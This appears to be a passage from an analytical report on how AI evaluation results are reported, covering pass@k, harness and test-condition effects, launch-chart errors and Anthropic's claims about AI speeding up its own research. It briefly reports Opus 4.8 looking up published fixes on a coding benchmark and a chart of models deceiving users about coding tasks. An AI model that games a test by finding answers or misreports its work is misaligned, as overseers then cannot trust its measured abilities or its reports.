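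Later studies have found that the result depends on the subject and the training method. In *INFUSER*, the trained model stayed ahead up to k = 128 on four mathematics benchmarks, but the original model overtook it at k = 4 on a general reasoning benchmark.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, suggest why standard training adds few new abilities. If every attempt at a problem fails, all get the same mark, so the model has no success to learn from. They added a small number of a teacher model's worked solutions to problems near the limit of what the model being trained could solve. Across five small models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points, while standard training lowered it by 0.5. Because the new solutions came from a teacher, the result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' conclusion about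 reinforcement learning on its own. Yue and colleagues had also found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions outperformed the original model at every k.

For a user who gets one answer, a rise from 26.1% to 42.5% is a real improvement, whichever side is right. The dispute matters more to anyone predicting what a model could do after further training. A high pass@k with a low pass@1 shows that the model can already produce right answers, which training might make more frequent. But training may leave much of that potential unused. For every training method Yue and colleagues compared, the trained model's pass@1 was still more than 40 points below the original model's pass@256.

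### Rankings from a limited number of attempts

Hariri and colleagues object to pass@k for a different reason, which is that rankings based on it can be unstable. In their Bayesian alternative, the tester begins by treating every success rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely for each question, then updates this belief with the results. After *c* right answers in *N* attempts, the estimate for that question is

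(*c* + 1) / (*N* + 2).

If a model answers a question correctly in all four attempts, its estimated success rate on that question is 83% rather than 100%, because a model that sometimes fails could easily have been right four times. The tester averages these estimates over all questions and calculates an interval for the average. The interval narrows as the number of attempts grows.

Hariri and colleagues tried this on 11 models and four sets of competition mathematics problems, with up to 80 attempts per problem. They measured how many attempts each method took to settle on the ranking that all 80 attempts gave. On one competition, their method needed about 44 attempts on average and pass@k about 70. On another, the figures were 27 and 49. On the two AIME sets, pass@k often never settled.

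Part of this advantage is built in, because the Bayesian estimates always rank models in the same order as average accuracy, and the researchers used average accuracy over 80 attempts as the correct ranking. Pass@8 measures something else, so its ranking may differ without being wrong. The study is better evidence that testers should average single attempts when they want to know which model is more accurate on a single attempt.

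### Unit tests counted as attempts

Pass@k can also be miscalculated. Another paper called *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the formula in which *n* is the number of unit tests for a single program and *c* is the number it passes. This is a mistake because *n* should count independent attempts, and the tests all check the same attempt.

In one example, one program passes four of its ten tests and another passes two of its five, so both are faulty. But if someone counts the tests as attempts, the pass@5 formula gives 97.6% for the first program and 100% for the second. In a simulation with three artificial coding agents, the same mistake produced scores of 96% to 98%, while the correct calculation gave 0% to 12.5%.

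The mistake is serious but may not be common. Jiang and colleagues attribute it to current benchmarks in general, but they demonstrate it only in their own software, with synthetic data, and name no other benchmark with this mistake.

They also found a related problem in a small test, where an agent attempted five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs and requested changes in real programs. The agent passed an average of 80% of the unit tests but fully solved only one of the five tasks. On one of the failed tasks, it passed all 644 tests of features that already worked but neither of the two tests of the change it was supposed to make. The average share of tests passed is therefore a poor measure of how often such an agent completes a task.

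### When several attempts are a fair test

Pass@k is a fair measure if someone can easily recognize a right answer. A programmer with a thorough set of tests can run a model 100 times and keep a program that passes, and a mathematician can do the same with proofs that a computer can check. A single-attempt score would understate the model's value to both of them. They still have to pay for 100 attempts, and the programmer's tests have to be good enough to reject wrong programs.

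Counting success in any of several attempts is relevant when a single success can do harm. If a model has a 1% chance of breaking into a computer system on each attempt, an attacker who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of getting in. This is one reason METR advises measuring the best performance testers can get from a model. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that failed ones use few resources and go unnoticed. If the system locks the attacker out after three attempts, the chance falls to 3%.

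The measure misleads when the user gets one try and cannot check the answer, as with most medical or legal questions. Jiang and colleagues argue that it also misleads for coding agents, because each run is slow and expensive, so engineers run an agent once and need it to work. Their argument applies less to an engineer who has good tests and can afford a second run.

For a task that a company repeats every day, pass^k is more relevant, though it can understate how useful a model is. A model with a pass^8 of 17% may still be useful if its users notice its failures and try again.

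### Figures that let readers judge

The most useful figure is each model's single-attempt score, averaged over several runs. A developer who also publishes a score based on more attempts should state how many there were, how the system chose the final answer, and what each task cost. All the models compared should get the same number of attempts and the same selection method. For multiple-choice tests, readers also need the score that random guessing would produce.

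Reporting how many tasks the model solved in every attempt, in only some attempts and in none would help distinguish models that have the same average but behave differently in use. These counts require no extra testing, since the tester already has the result of each attempt.

When a developer publishes only pass@k, readers can still work out limits for the single-attempt score. It cannot be higher than pass@k, and it is lowest if the model has the same chance on every task, in which case it is

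1 − (1 − pass@k)^(1/*k*).

A model with a pass@10 of 60% could therefore have a single-attempt score anywhere from 9% to 60%. Codex solved 70.2% of problems within 100 attempts, so its single-attempt score could have been anywhere from 1.2% to 70.2%. It was 28.8%.

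## Comparing models tested under different conditions

The number of attempts is one of many test conditions that can change a score. Before anyone subtracts one model's score from another's, the two tests should have the same prompt, any worked examples, tools, harness, computing budget, tasks, benchmark version, scoring rule and date. The harness is the software that gives the model its task, runs the commands the model issues, and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see.

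If any of these differ, the gap between two scores mixes a difference between the models with a difference between the tests.

### How much the conditions matter

Several testers have run the same model under different conditions. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* collects some of these measurements, including one by the developer MiniMax. Others come from the coding-tool maker Cursor, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers a benchmark of puzzle games with unexplained rules. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, measures how much scores vary between runs of the same test.

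| What changed | Model and benchmark | Effect on the score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and temperature | gpt-oss, GPQA Diamond | between 74% and 80% | Epoch AI |
| Harness | GPT-5, SWE-bench Verified | up to 11% | Epoch AI |
| Software connection to the model | MiniMax's model, tau-bench | 23 points | Epoch AI |
| Access to the web and project history | Claude Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% with, 73.0% without | Cursor |
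| Memory and processor limits | a Claude model, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 6 points | Anthropic |
| Reasoning effort, low to maximum | GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 17.5% to 62.7% | ARC Prize |
| Nothing (repeated runs) | three models, SWE-bench Verified | 2.2 to 6.0 points | Bjarnason and colleagues |

The last row is a baseline for the others, because a gap of a few points between single runs may be due to chance even when all the conditions match. The differences between prompts in the first row were not statistically significant. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, and Epoch AI saw similar variation when it repeated the test with the same prompt.

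A coding agent is a model that works by running commands and reacting to the results. The memory available to it can affect its test score, because it has to install and run software. Anthropic tested an agent under six sets of resource limits. At exactly the benchmark's recommended limits, 5.8% of runs failed for technical reasons, often because the system stopped a program that had briefly used too much memory. Tripling the limits prevented most of these failures but barely changed the score, since most of the affected runs would have failed anyway. With still more memory, the agent solved tasks it could not solve before, for instance by installing large software packages. Anthropic advises readers to be skeptical of leads below three points unless the set-ups match and the testers have documented them.

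Cursor found that Opus 4.8 had looked up the published fix, instead of working one out, in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real programming tasks. Those successes account for about 55 points of its score. But the score fell by only 14 points when Cursor blocked the sources of these fixes, so Opus could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the answers. The score of Cursor's own model fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, which widened Opus's lead from 12 points to 19.

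Leaving out tasks can also change a model's score. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of technical problems. If a model solves 70% of the 477, its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%. A new version of a benchmark can change far more of the tasks. According to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems in FrontierMath in June 2026, so nobody can safely compare scores from the old and new versions.

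The date of a task matters partly because older tasks may be in a model's training data. Communications of the ACM's *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering* notes that models do far worse on SWE-bench-Live, a collection of newer tasks, than on the original SWE-bench. The gap may be due to contamination, though the newer tasks could also be harder.

### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4

When Google introduced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it announced a score of 90.04% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Google's report *Gemini* (2023) lists GPT-4's 86.4% as the previous best score and 89.8% as the level of human experts.

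GPT-4 saw five worked examples and gave one answer to each question. Gemini produced 32 answers to each question, with step-by-step reasoning. If enough of those answers agreed, Google counted the answer they agreed on. Otherwise, it used a single answer that Gemini gave without written reasoning.

The main results table in Google's report also includes scores for both models under each method.

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Gemini's lead |
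|---|---|---|---|
| Headline: 32 answers for Gemini, five examples for GPT-4 | 90.04% | 86.4% | 3.6 points |
| 32 answers for both | 90.04% | 87.29% | 2.8 points |
| Five examples for both | 83.7% | 86.4% | −2.7 points |

MMLU has so many questions that sampling error is unlikely to explain any of these gaps. Using 32 answers per question added 6.3 points to Gemini's score but less than one point to GPT-4's, so which model was ahead depended on the method. Gemini also passed the human level only with 32 answers. The bottom row was more relevant to a customer who wanted one quick answer per question.

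Google designed the 32-answer method, and a method designed by OpenAI might have suited GPT-4 better. Using the same method for both models therefore removes the most obvious unfairness but doesn't make the comparison neutral.

Google also wrote that Gemini had raised the best score on MMMU, a test of questions about images, by more than five points. Gemini scored 62.4% by majority vote over 32 answers to each question, while GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, scored 56.8% with one answer. With one answer each, Gemini's lead was 2.6 points, and it was ahead in four of the six subject areas instead of five. Google published all of these figures in the same report, so readers could correct the five-point claim themselves.

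### Claude 3 and an older GPT-4

A product name can cover several models. The "GPT-4" that Anthropic compared with Claude 3 Opus in 2024 was gpt-4-0314, the March 2023 version, although OpenAI by then offered newer versions called GPT-4 Turbo.

On GPQA, the set of difficult science questions that includes GPQA Diamond, Anthropic's table showed Opus ahead of the old GPT-4 by 50.4% to 35.7%. According to Chan, Opus was only slightly ahead of GPT-4 Turbo. The choice of GPT-4 version made little difference on MMLU, where Opus scored 86.8%, the old GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4 Turbo 86.5%.

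Anthropic mentioned in a footnote that researchers at Microsoft had reported higher scores for GPT-4. Those scores were higher because the researchers had tested GPT-4 Turbo. Chan read their code and found none of the special prompts that a reader might have thought explained the difference.

Anthropic quoted OpenAI's published scores. It could have tested the current GPT-4 itself, as Google had done a few months earlier for some of the GPT-4 scores it reported.

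### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

When OpenAI presented its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, chief research officer Mark Chen said that it scored over 25% on FrontierMath "in aggressive test-time compute settings", while every model then available scored below 2%, according to Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while working on an answer.

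OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch AI tested it and found a score of about 10%, according to *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025). *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini scored higher, between 15% and 19%. Someone who relied on the December figure would have expected o3 to score well above o4-mini.

One explanation for the public o3's lower score on FrontierMath is that the December system probably used more computing power, which would make its 25% an upper bound. Another is that OpenAI had changed the model. Wenda Zhou, who works at OpenAI, said the company had made it cheaper to run and more useful in general, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. Separate tests by the ARC Prize Foundation support this. The released o3 was much weaker at reasoning puzzles than the December preview,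 according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. Epoch AI had also updated FrontierMath in the meantime, so the problems weren't quite the same.

The model, the computing and the problems all differed between the two tests, so it is impossible to tell from the published scores how much of the 15-point gap came from each. To find out, a tester would have to run the December system on the April problems, then reduce its computing, then switch to the released model. OpenAI's 25% may well have been accurate for the system it tested, but it was misleading as a forecast of what customers would get. Only specialists were likely to understand the phrase "aggressive test-time compute settings" as a warning.

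### Coding scores in September 2026

In one week of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released new models. Each published a score on DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 67.4%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 75.4%. A reader who ranked the models by these scores would conclude that Meta had the best coding model and that Anthropic was far behind.

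Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, traced the sources of the scores in the companies' comparison tables. Google and Meta took their rivals' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard. OpenAI's table repeats a block of four Terminal-Bench scores from Anthropic's. Marie does not object to reusing a published score if the test conditions match. But a developer may test its own new model with the latest harness and the highest effort setting, then compare the result with older or lower-effort scores for its rivals.

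Chance alone could explain the order of the top three. Their scores span 1.7 points, or about two tasks, and *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), the benchmark's own page, gives margins of error of four to six points for two leading scores. With margins that size, the eight-point gap between Muse Spark and Fable 5.1 is close to the largest that chance could explain.

On another test, AutomationBench, scores varied more with the testing conditions than with the model. Anthropic published scores of 26.9% for its Opus 5 and 19.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta published 50.3% and 46.7% for the same two models. Opus leads by about seven points in Anthropic's results and four in Meta's. But a reader who took Opus's score from Anthropic and Sol's from Meta would find Sol about 20 points ahead.

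*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) uses archived copies to show that OpenAI's own table changed after publication. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Astra stayed at 97.6%, while Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. That tier has 43 problems, two of them public, and the percentages match whole numbers of problems solved out of the other 41. Astra's total was 40 throughout, while Fable 5.1's went from 36 to 32 and then to 34. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run.

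In another change, OpenAI raised the score of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%. It then considered reversing the change because the higher score came from a level of reasoning that customers could not buy.

Even a single leaderboard can mix conditions. The programmer Dan Luu examined two coding benchmarks, DeepSWE and Senior SWE-Bench, after seeing people use them to prove that their favorite model was best. Luu points out in *Bad benchmarks and evals* that Senior SWE-Bench's headline results use the maximum effort setting for Anthropic's models but a lower one for OpenAI's. Two scores in that ranking, 25.0% and 24.4%, came from one run per task.

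Senior SWE-Bench also grades whether a solution is "tasteful", which requires it to be less than twice as long as a reference solution. One model passed with 121 lines when the reference had 61, and would have failed with 122. On another task, Opus 4.7 failed with code that seemed to Luu to do exactly what the reference did in more lines. A language model does part of the grading. When Luu had a coding agent repeat the grading ten times, the verdict on taste differed from the official one 23% of the time. With a different model as grader, the number of solutions judged tasteful fell by more than half.

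Luu's objection to DeepSWE is about relevance. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.8 on the benchmark by 67% to 54%, doing better on 57 tasks, worse on 22 and equally well on 34. Only four of the 79 tasks where the models' results differed were in Rust, a language Luu often uses coding agents for, and only one of those resembled Luu's recent work. The score could still be a good guide for programmers whose work is closer to the tasks. Luu was suspicious of both benchmarks partly because their rankings contradicted personal experience, which is itself an uncontrolled test. The findings about length limits and grading don't depend on that experience.

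### What counts as a solved task

SWE-bench Verified counts a code change as correct if it passes automatic tests. The maintainers of a real project also consider its style and whether it breaks something the tests don't cover. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how much this difference in scoring matters.

In a METR study, four maintainers from three software projects reviewed 296 code changes by five AI models, of which 265 had passed the automatic tests. METR did not tell them who or what had written each change. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted in the past, and approved only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%.

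After this adjustment, the models' scores averaged 24 points lower than with the automatic tests, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged into the project. Without the adjustment, the average gap was 35 points. The 68% comes from only 47 changes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty.

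The maintainers' stricter standard affected some models more than others. METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than the Anthropic models', so a ranking by automatic tests may place GPT-5 too high. Scores also seemed to rise about 10 points a year more slowly under the maintainers' standard than under automatic tests, but METR considers the evidence for this weak. The difference was no longer significant when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

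These results do not show that the models could not write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer can usually revise a change after a review. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that also works. In METR's small check of changes that had failed the tests, the maintainers would have accepted a change for one of the 27 tasks.

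### One harness for all, or each developer's own

Even testing every model in the same harness may not make a comparison fair, because a harness can suit one model better than another. The memory limits in Anthropic's experiment are an example, since a tight limit favors models that write lean code and a generous one favors models that begin by installing large packages.

OpenAI made the strongest case against testing every model with the same harness in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3. Scores on this benchmark depend on how few actions a model needs compared with people. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record of the game became too long. OpenAI's models learn to work with their earlier reasoning, and ChatGPT lets them keep it. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3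 benchmark* (2026) reports that when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the record instead of cutting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

OpenAI had an interest in that result, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found a similar effect. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's own memory features. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. The harness also changed how much reasoning effort mattered, with scores differing by 45 points across effort settings in the standard harness but all falling between 96.7% and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features.

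The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* presented the 62.7% as a correction to the 99.9%. The title is only partly right, because the 62.7% also came from a harness. ARC Prize uses one score to compare models through the same minimal interface and the other to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. It now publishes both scores with labels.

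A model's score can vary greatly with the harness. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, about 32 points below Astra's score in the standard harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a nearly perfect score for Opus 5 in another harness. Strands Agents tested its own harness, so the result needs independent confirmation. If it holds up, Astra's lead shows that Astra copes better with a minimal interface, and the benchmark is too easy to separate the two models when both have good tools.

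A developer's own harness does not always improve a model's score. METR usually estimates time horizons, the length of task a model can complete, with two simple harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. Critics suspected that this understated the abilities of models that developers sell with specialized coding software. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex.

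To allow for chance, METR used bootstrapping, which meant redrawing its data at random many times and recalculating the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, close to the 50% expected if the two performed equally well. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it may have been worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. Quadrupling the limit on the text that Opus could process in Claude Code made almost no difference.

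One likely reason is that people normally use Claude Code and Codex interactively. METR's tests have no user, but GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more if the user wanted. The result might also differ for GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model made for Codex. METR's findings and ARC Prize's are compatible, because ReAct and Triframe are workable harnesses for long tasks, while the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness took away information that the models relied on.

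Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and using the leading commercial products to find out what the best systems can do. The drawback of letting developers choose their own harness is that they can keep adjusting it until it fits the benchmark. A compromise would be to give every system the same tasks, scoring and spending limit, and leave the rest to the developers. This would compare products, which are what most customers buy.

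### What independent tests can settle

An independent tester can settle which of two models does better in a particular set-up by running both on the same tasks, with the same budget and scoring. The tester doesn't have to rely on outdated scores for rivals and isn't tempted to publish only favorable results. A test of Claude 3 Opus against the then-current GPT-4 Turbo would have prevented much of the confusion in 2024. A common test could also show which of the two sets of AutomationBench scores, if either, outsiders can reproduce.

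Running every model in the same harness cannot show that an announced score was false if the developer tested a different system, as with o3. It also does not remove the advantage a developer gains from access to the questions. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems.

Independent tests can also understate the capabilities of new models. Outsiders often run openly available models through hosting companies, and Epoch AI found that these companies served a newer model noticeably worse than established ones. Some returned empty or incomplete answers, and others refused requests because of traffic limits. If the tester counts these failures as wrong answers, faults in the service lower the model's score. A low independent score soon after a launch may therefore rise once the hosting companies fix their software.

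The most informative way to compare two models across two plausible harnesses is to run each model in both. If the same model leads in both harnesses, the ranking probably doesn't depend on which of the two is used. If the order changes, as it did between the two methods in Google's Gemini report, the tester should publish the results from both harnesses and say what kind of use each harness resembles.

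## Launch charts and productivity multiples from AI companies

A developer can test its models fairly and still mislead people when it presents the results. Some launch charts contained simple drawing errors. AI companies also publish figures about their own productivity, such as "8x as much code". These are harder to interpret than benchmark scores because "productivity" can mean several things.

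### Mistakes and missing margins in launch charts

When OpenAI presented GPT-5 in a livestream in August 2025, it showed a bar chart of scores on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 scored 74.9% with reasoning and 52.8% without it, while o3 scored 69.1% and GPT-4o 30.8%. But the bars for o3 and GPT-4o were the same height, and the part of GPT-5's bar labeled 52.8% rose above both. Viewers who looked only at the bars would have thought GPT-5 beat o3 even without reasoning, when it scored 16 points lower.

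Another chart showed how often models deceived users about coding tasks. GPT-5's bar was labeled 50.0% but was shorter than o3's, which was labeled 47.4%. OpenAI's written announcement gave GPT-5's rate as 16.5%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the episode a "mega chart screwup" and said the charts in the written announcement were correct.

Carelessness explains these errors better than intent does. The first chart had the true scores printed on it, so anyone could see that the bars were wrong, and the false label on the second made GPT-5 look more deceptive than it was. But careless errors may still favor the developer, if its staff are slower to notice the ones that make their model look good.

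Viewers are less likely to notice when tables omit margins of error, as OpenAI's do for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic gives a standard error of 3.5 to 5 points per model on one benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Science, in the notes to its Claude Opus 5.5 results. With standard errors of that size, two independently tested models must score about 10 to 14 points apart before the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero.

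### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, argues that AI is already speeding up the development of AI. Its best-known figure is that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2024.

The essay's main text compares 2026 with 2024, but its introduction gives the baseline as "2021-2025". Fortune (2026) wrote "before 2025". Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, so 2024 alone and all four years give nearly the same baseline. Including 2025 would raise it, because output was already rising that year and reached 2.5 times the old level by the last quarter. A reader who relied on the introduction would therefore overestimate how much code Anthropic now produces.

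"The typical engineer" is also inexact. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR who analyzed the claim, notes that the figure is total code divided by the number of contributors, so it doesn't measure the median engineer's output. If nine out of ten engineers merged the same amount of code as before and the tenth merged 71 times as much, the average would still be 8 times as high.

Anthropic also reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026. If total output is 8 times as high as before 2025, the remaining 20% could be as much as 1.6 times what engineers merged then, although other software generated some of it. The 80% figure therefore doesn't mean that engineers do a fifth of the work they used to.

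Lines of code measure volume, and two programs that do the same thing can differ greatly in length. Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It says it does not reward staff for writing more lines, which removes one obvious reason to pad the code. Giansiracusa, a critic quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, thinks the growth in AI-written code shows that AI is helpful but not that it has made "a great leap".

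Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but they were probably worth less to Anthropic than four years of an engineer's time, or someone would have started on them earlier.

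### From code to research

Kwa tried to work out how much more research Anthropic's staff would produce if they wrote 8 times as much code. The model has two inputs, code (*c*) and all other work (*r*), such as planning experiments and discussing results. In its simplest version, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function, research output is

*Y* = *c*^*b* × *r*^(1 − *b*),

where *b* is the share of working time that researchers spent on code before AI. Suppose AI multiplies the amount of code by *M* and does nothing for the other work. Dividing the new output by the old one cancels everything except the change in code, so research output rises by a factor of

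*U* = *M*^*b*.

With *M* = 8 and half the time spent on code, *U* is the square root of 8, or 2.83. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of the values people considered reasonable. The result depends heavily on this choice. If researchers had spent 30% of their time on code, *U* would be 1.87, and at 70% it would be 4.29.

The result depends much less on how well code and other work can replace each other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in the simple version. Kwa repeated the calculation with other values, assuming that researchers divide their time in the most productive way.

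| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8.0 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 (good substitutes) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers will move time from coding to that work, so they can produce 8 times as much code only if AI makes coding far more than 8 times as fast. If code is a good substitute for the other work, they will spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough. The two effects nearly cancel out because 8 happens to be close to *e*² (7.39), where small changes in the elasticity have no effect on *U*. The elasticity would matter more for an increase much larger or smaller than eightfold.

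AI may also speed up unimportant code more than important code, such as the code for a large experiment. Kwa allowed for this by assuming that the speed-up for important code is the cube root of the speed-up for unimportant code. If half of all coding time had gone to unimportant code, an eightfold increase in total code would mean that people write unimportant code 22.6 times as fast and important code 2.8 times as fast. Research output would then rise by a factor of 2.49. Across the cases Kwa considers plausible, the factor is between 2.33 and 2.66.

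More productive researchers do not speed up AI research by the same factor, because experiments also need computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, estimates that the pace of AI research and development is proportional to

labor^0.55 × computing^0.45.

With 2.83 times the labor and the same computing power, the pace is 1.77 times as fast. Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, is unsure about the weights. He also considers a labor weight of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would make the pace 1.37 or 2.07 times as fast, respectively.

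Greenblatt then attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better methods and the rest to larger training runs, which faster researchers do not provide. Applying this split to Kwa's figure gives ⅔ × 1.77 + ⅓, or about 1.5. An eightfold increase in code could therefore mean that AI as a whole improves only one and a half times as fast.

Kwa does not find a figure like 1.77 reassuring, because the conversion holds computing power constant while actual computing power is tripling every year. If computing power grew eightfold in two years and researchers became 3.5 times as productive, research would be about 5 times as fast, although AI assistance alone would only double the speed.

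### Reasons to doubt the conversion

The model treats each new line of code as equivalent to an old one, but AI may write longer code for the same purpose. One of METR's trials gives a rough idea of how much longer. Ten developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they couldn't. Adjusting for the middle estimate of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's increase in code from 8 to about 4.4 times, and Kwa's range for research output to between 1.84 and 2.08.

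Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more than that. Code per contributor rose from 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025 to 5.8 and then 8 times in the next two quarters. But AI was already writing most of the code at the start of this period, and Kwa's impression is that the newer models' code is not much wordier.

Researchers may also write code of little value. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to diagram all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. The model partly accounts for this, because extra code adds less and less to research output. It could still overstate the benefit if people spend too much time coding, for example because working with AI is fun.

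Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Nate Rush suggested that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times than 8 times. Kwa's simple formula would then give only a 1.6-times increase in research output. Rush also objects to drawing a strong conclusion from a single metric.

The estimate may also be too low, because Kwa assumed that AI does not speed up planning, writing and other work. If it speeds these up by 30%, research output rises by a factor of 3.2 instead of 2.83. Kwa's overall estimate is about 2.5.

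### A fourfold gain, according to staff

Anthropic published another multiple in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Technical staff it surveyed estimated, on average, that the model made them about 4 times as productive as working without any AI. According to *When AI builds itself*, the poll covered 130 people from Anthropic's research teams and concerned the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

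Greenblatt objected that the system card did not define productivity uplift and included almost no information about the survey. Anthropic later added details in another system card. Redwood Research lists four possible meanings of "productivity uplift".

| Meaning of uplift | Question |
|---|---|
| Serial labor acceleration | How much faster would everyone have to work without AI to be as useful as they are with it? |
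| Parallel labor acceleration | How many times as many people would the company need without AI? |
| Current work acceleration | How much longer would last week's work have taken without AI? |
| Share of work | What fraction of the work does AI do? |

The answers can differ greatly. Suppose an engineer spends four days of a five-day week on work that AI does not help with, then uses AI on the fifth day to build a dashboard that would otherwise have taken nine days. The same work would have taken 13 days without AI, so the current work acceleration is 2.6. But the engineer would never have spent nine days on a dashboard. If it is only as useful as two days of ordinary work, the engineer produced six days' worth of value in five days, or 1.2 times as much as without AI.

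Anthropic reduces this problem by asking about projects that staff would have worked on regardless, but people can still add a dashboard to those projects.

Greenblatt's own estimate of the serial labor acceleration is about 1.55, or 1.75 for engineering alone. Greenblatt calls this a low-confidence guess but thinks well-informed Anthropic employees would also choose a number closer to 1.5 than to 4. If the true value were 4, Greenblatt would expect automated AI research much sooner.

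In the same system card, Anthropic stated that AI assistance had not doubled its overall pace of progress, and Kwa quotes it as saying the increase was "well short of" a doubling. This is compatible with a fourfold productivity gain for individual staff because progress also depends on computing power. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would require a gain about ten times as large as the one staff reported, or roughly 40 times. If the pace of progress rises with a fixed power of the productivity gain, a fourfold gain makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

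By Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold serial labor acceleration would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, and doubling the pace of progress would require an acceleration of only about 5.3 times. Someone who believed both the survey and the formula would think Anthropic was close to a doubling, but by Anthropic's own conversion it is far from one. Anthropic has not published the calculation behind its estimate, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has a different view of how research works or gives its survey little weight.

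Anthropic's capability index gives some evidence that progress is accelerating. It combines many benchmarks, as Epoch AI's index does, and it rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the period up to Mythos Preview as before, depending on where the later period is taken to begin. Anthropic attributes the rise to human discoveries. It interviewed the researchers involved, who confirmed that AI had not helped significantly, but it keeps the details secret.

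Anthropic added that any such acceleration would be due to earlier models, not the one it was assessing. Greenblatt thinks this is backward, because a better model should speed up research even more. The system card for the later Claude Mythos 5 reports another jump of similar size, which Anthropic interprets as steady progress. Anthropic again found no sustained doubling due to AI, based partly on unpublished internal measures.

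The main figures can now be compared directly.

| Multiple | What it describes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Code merged per contributor, compared with 2024 | Anthropic |
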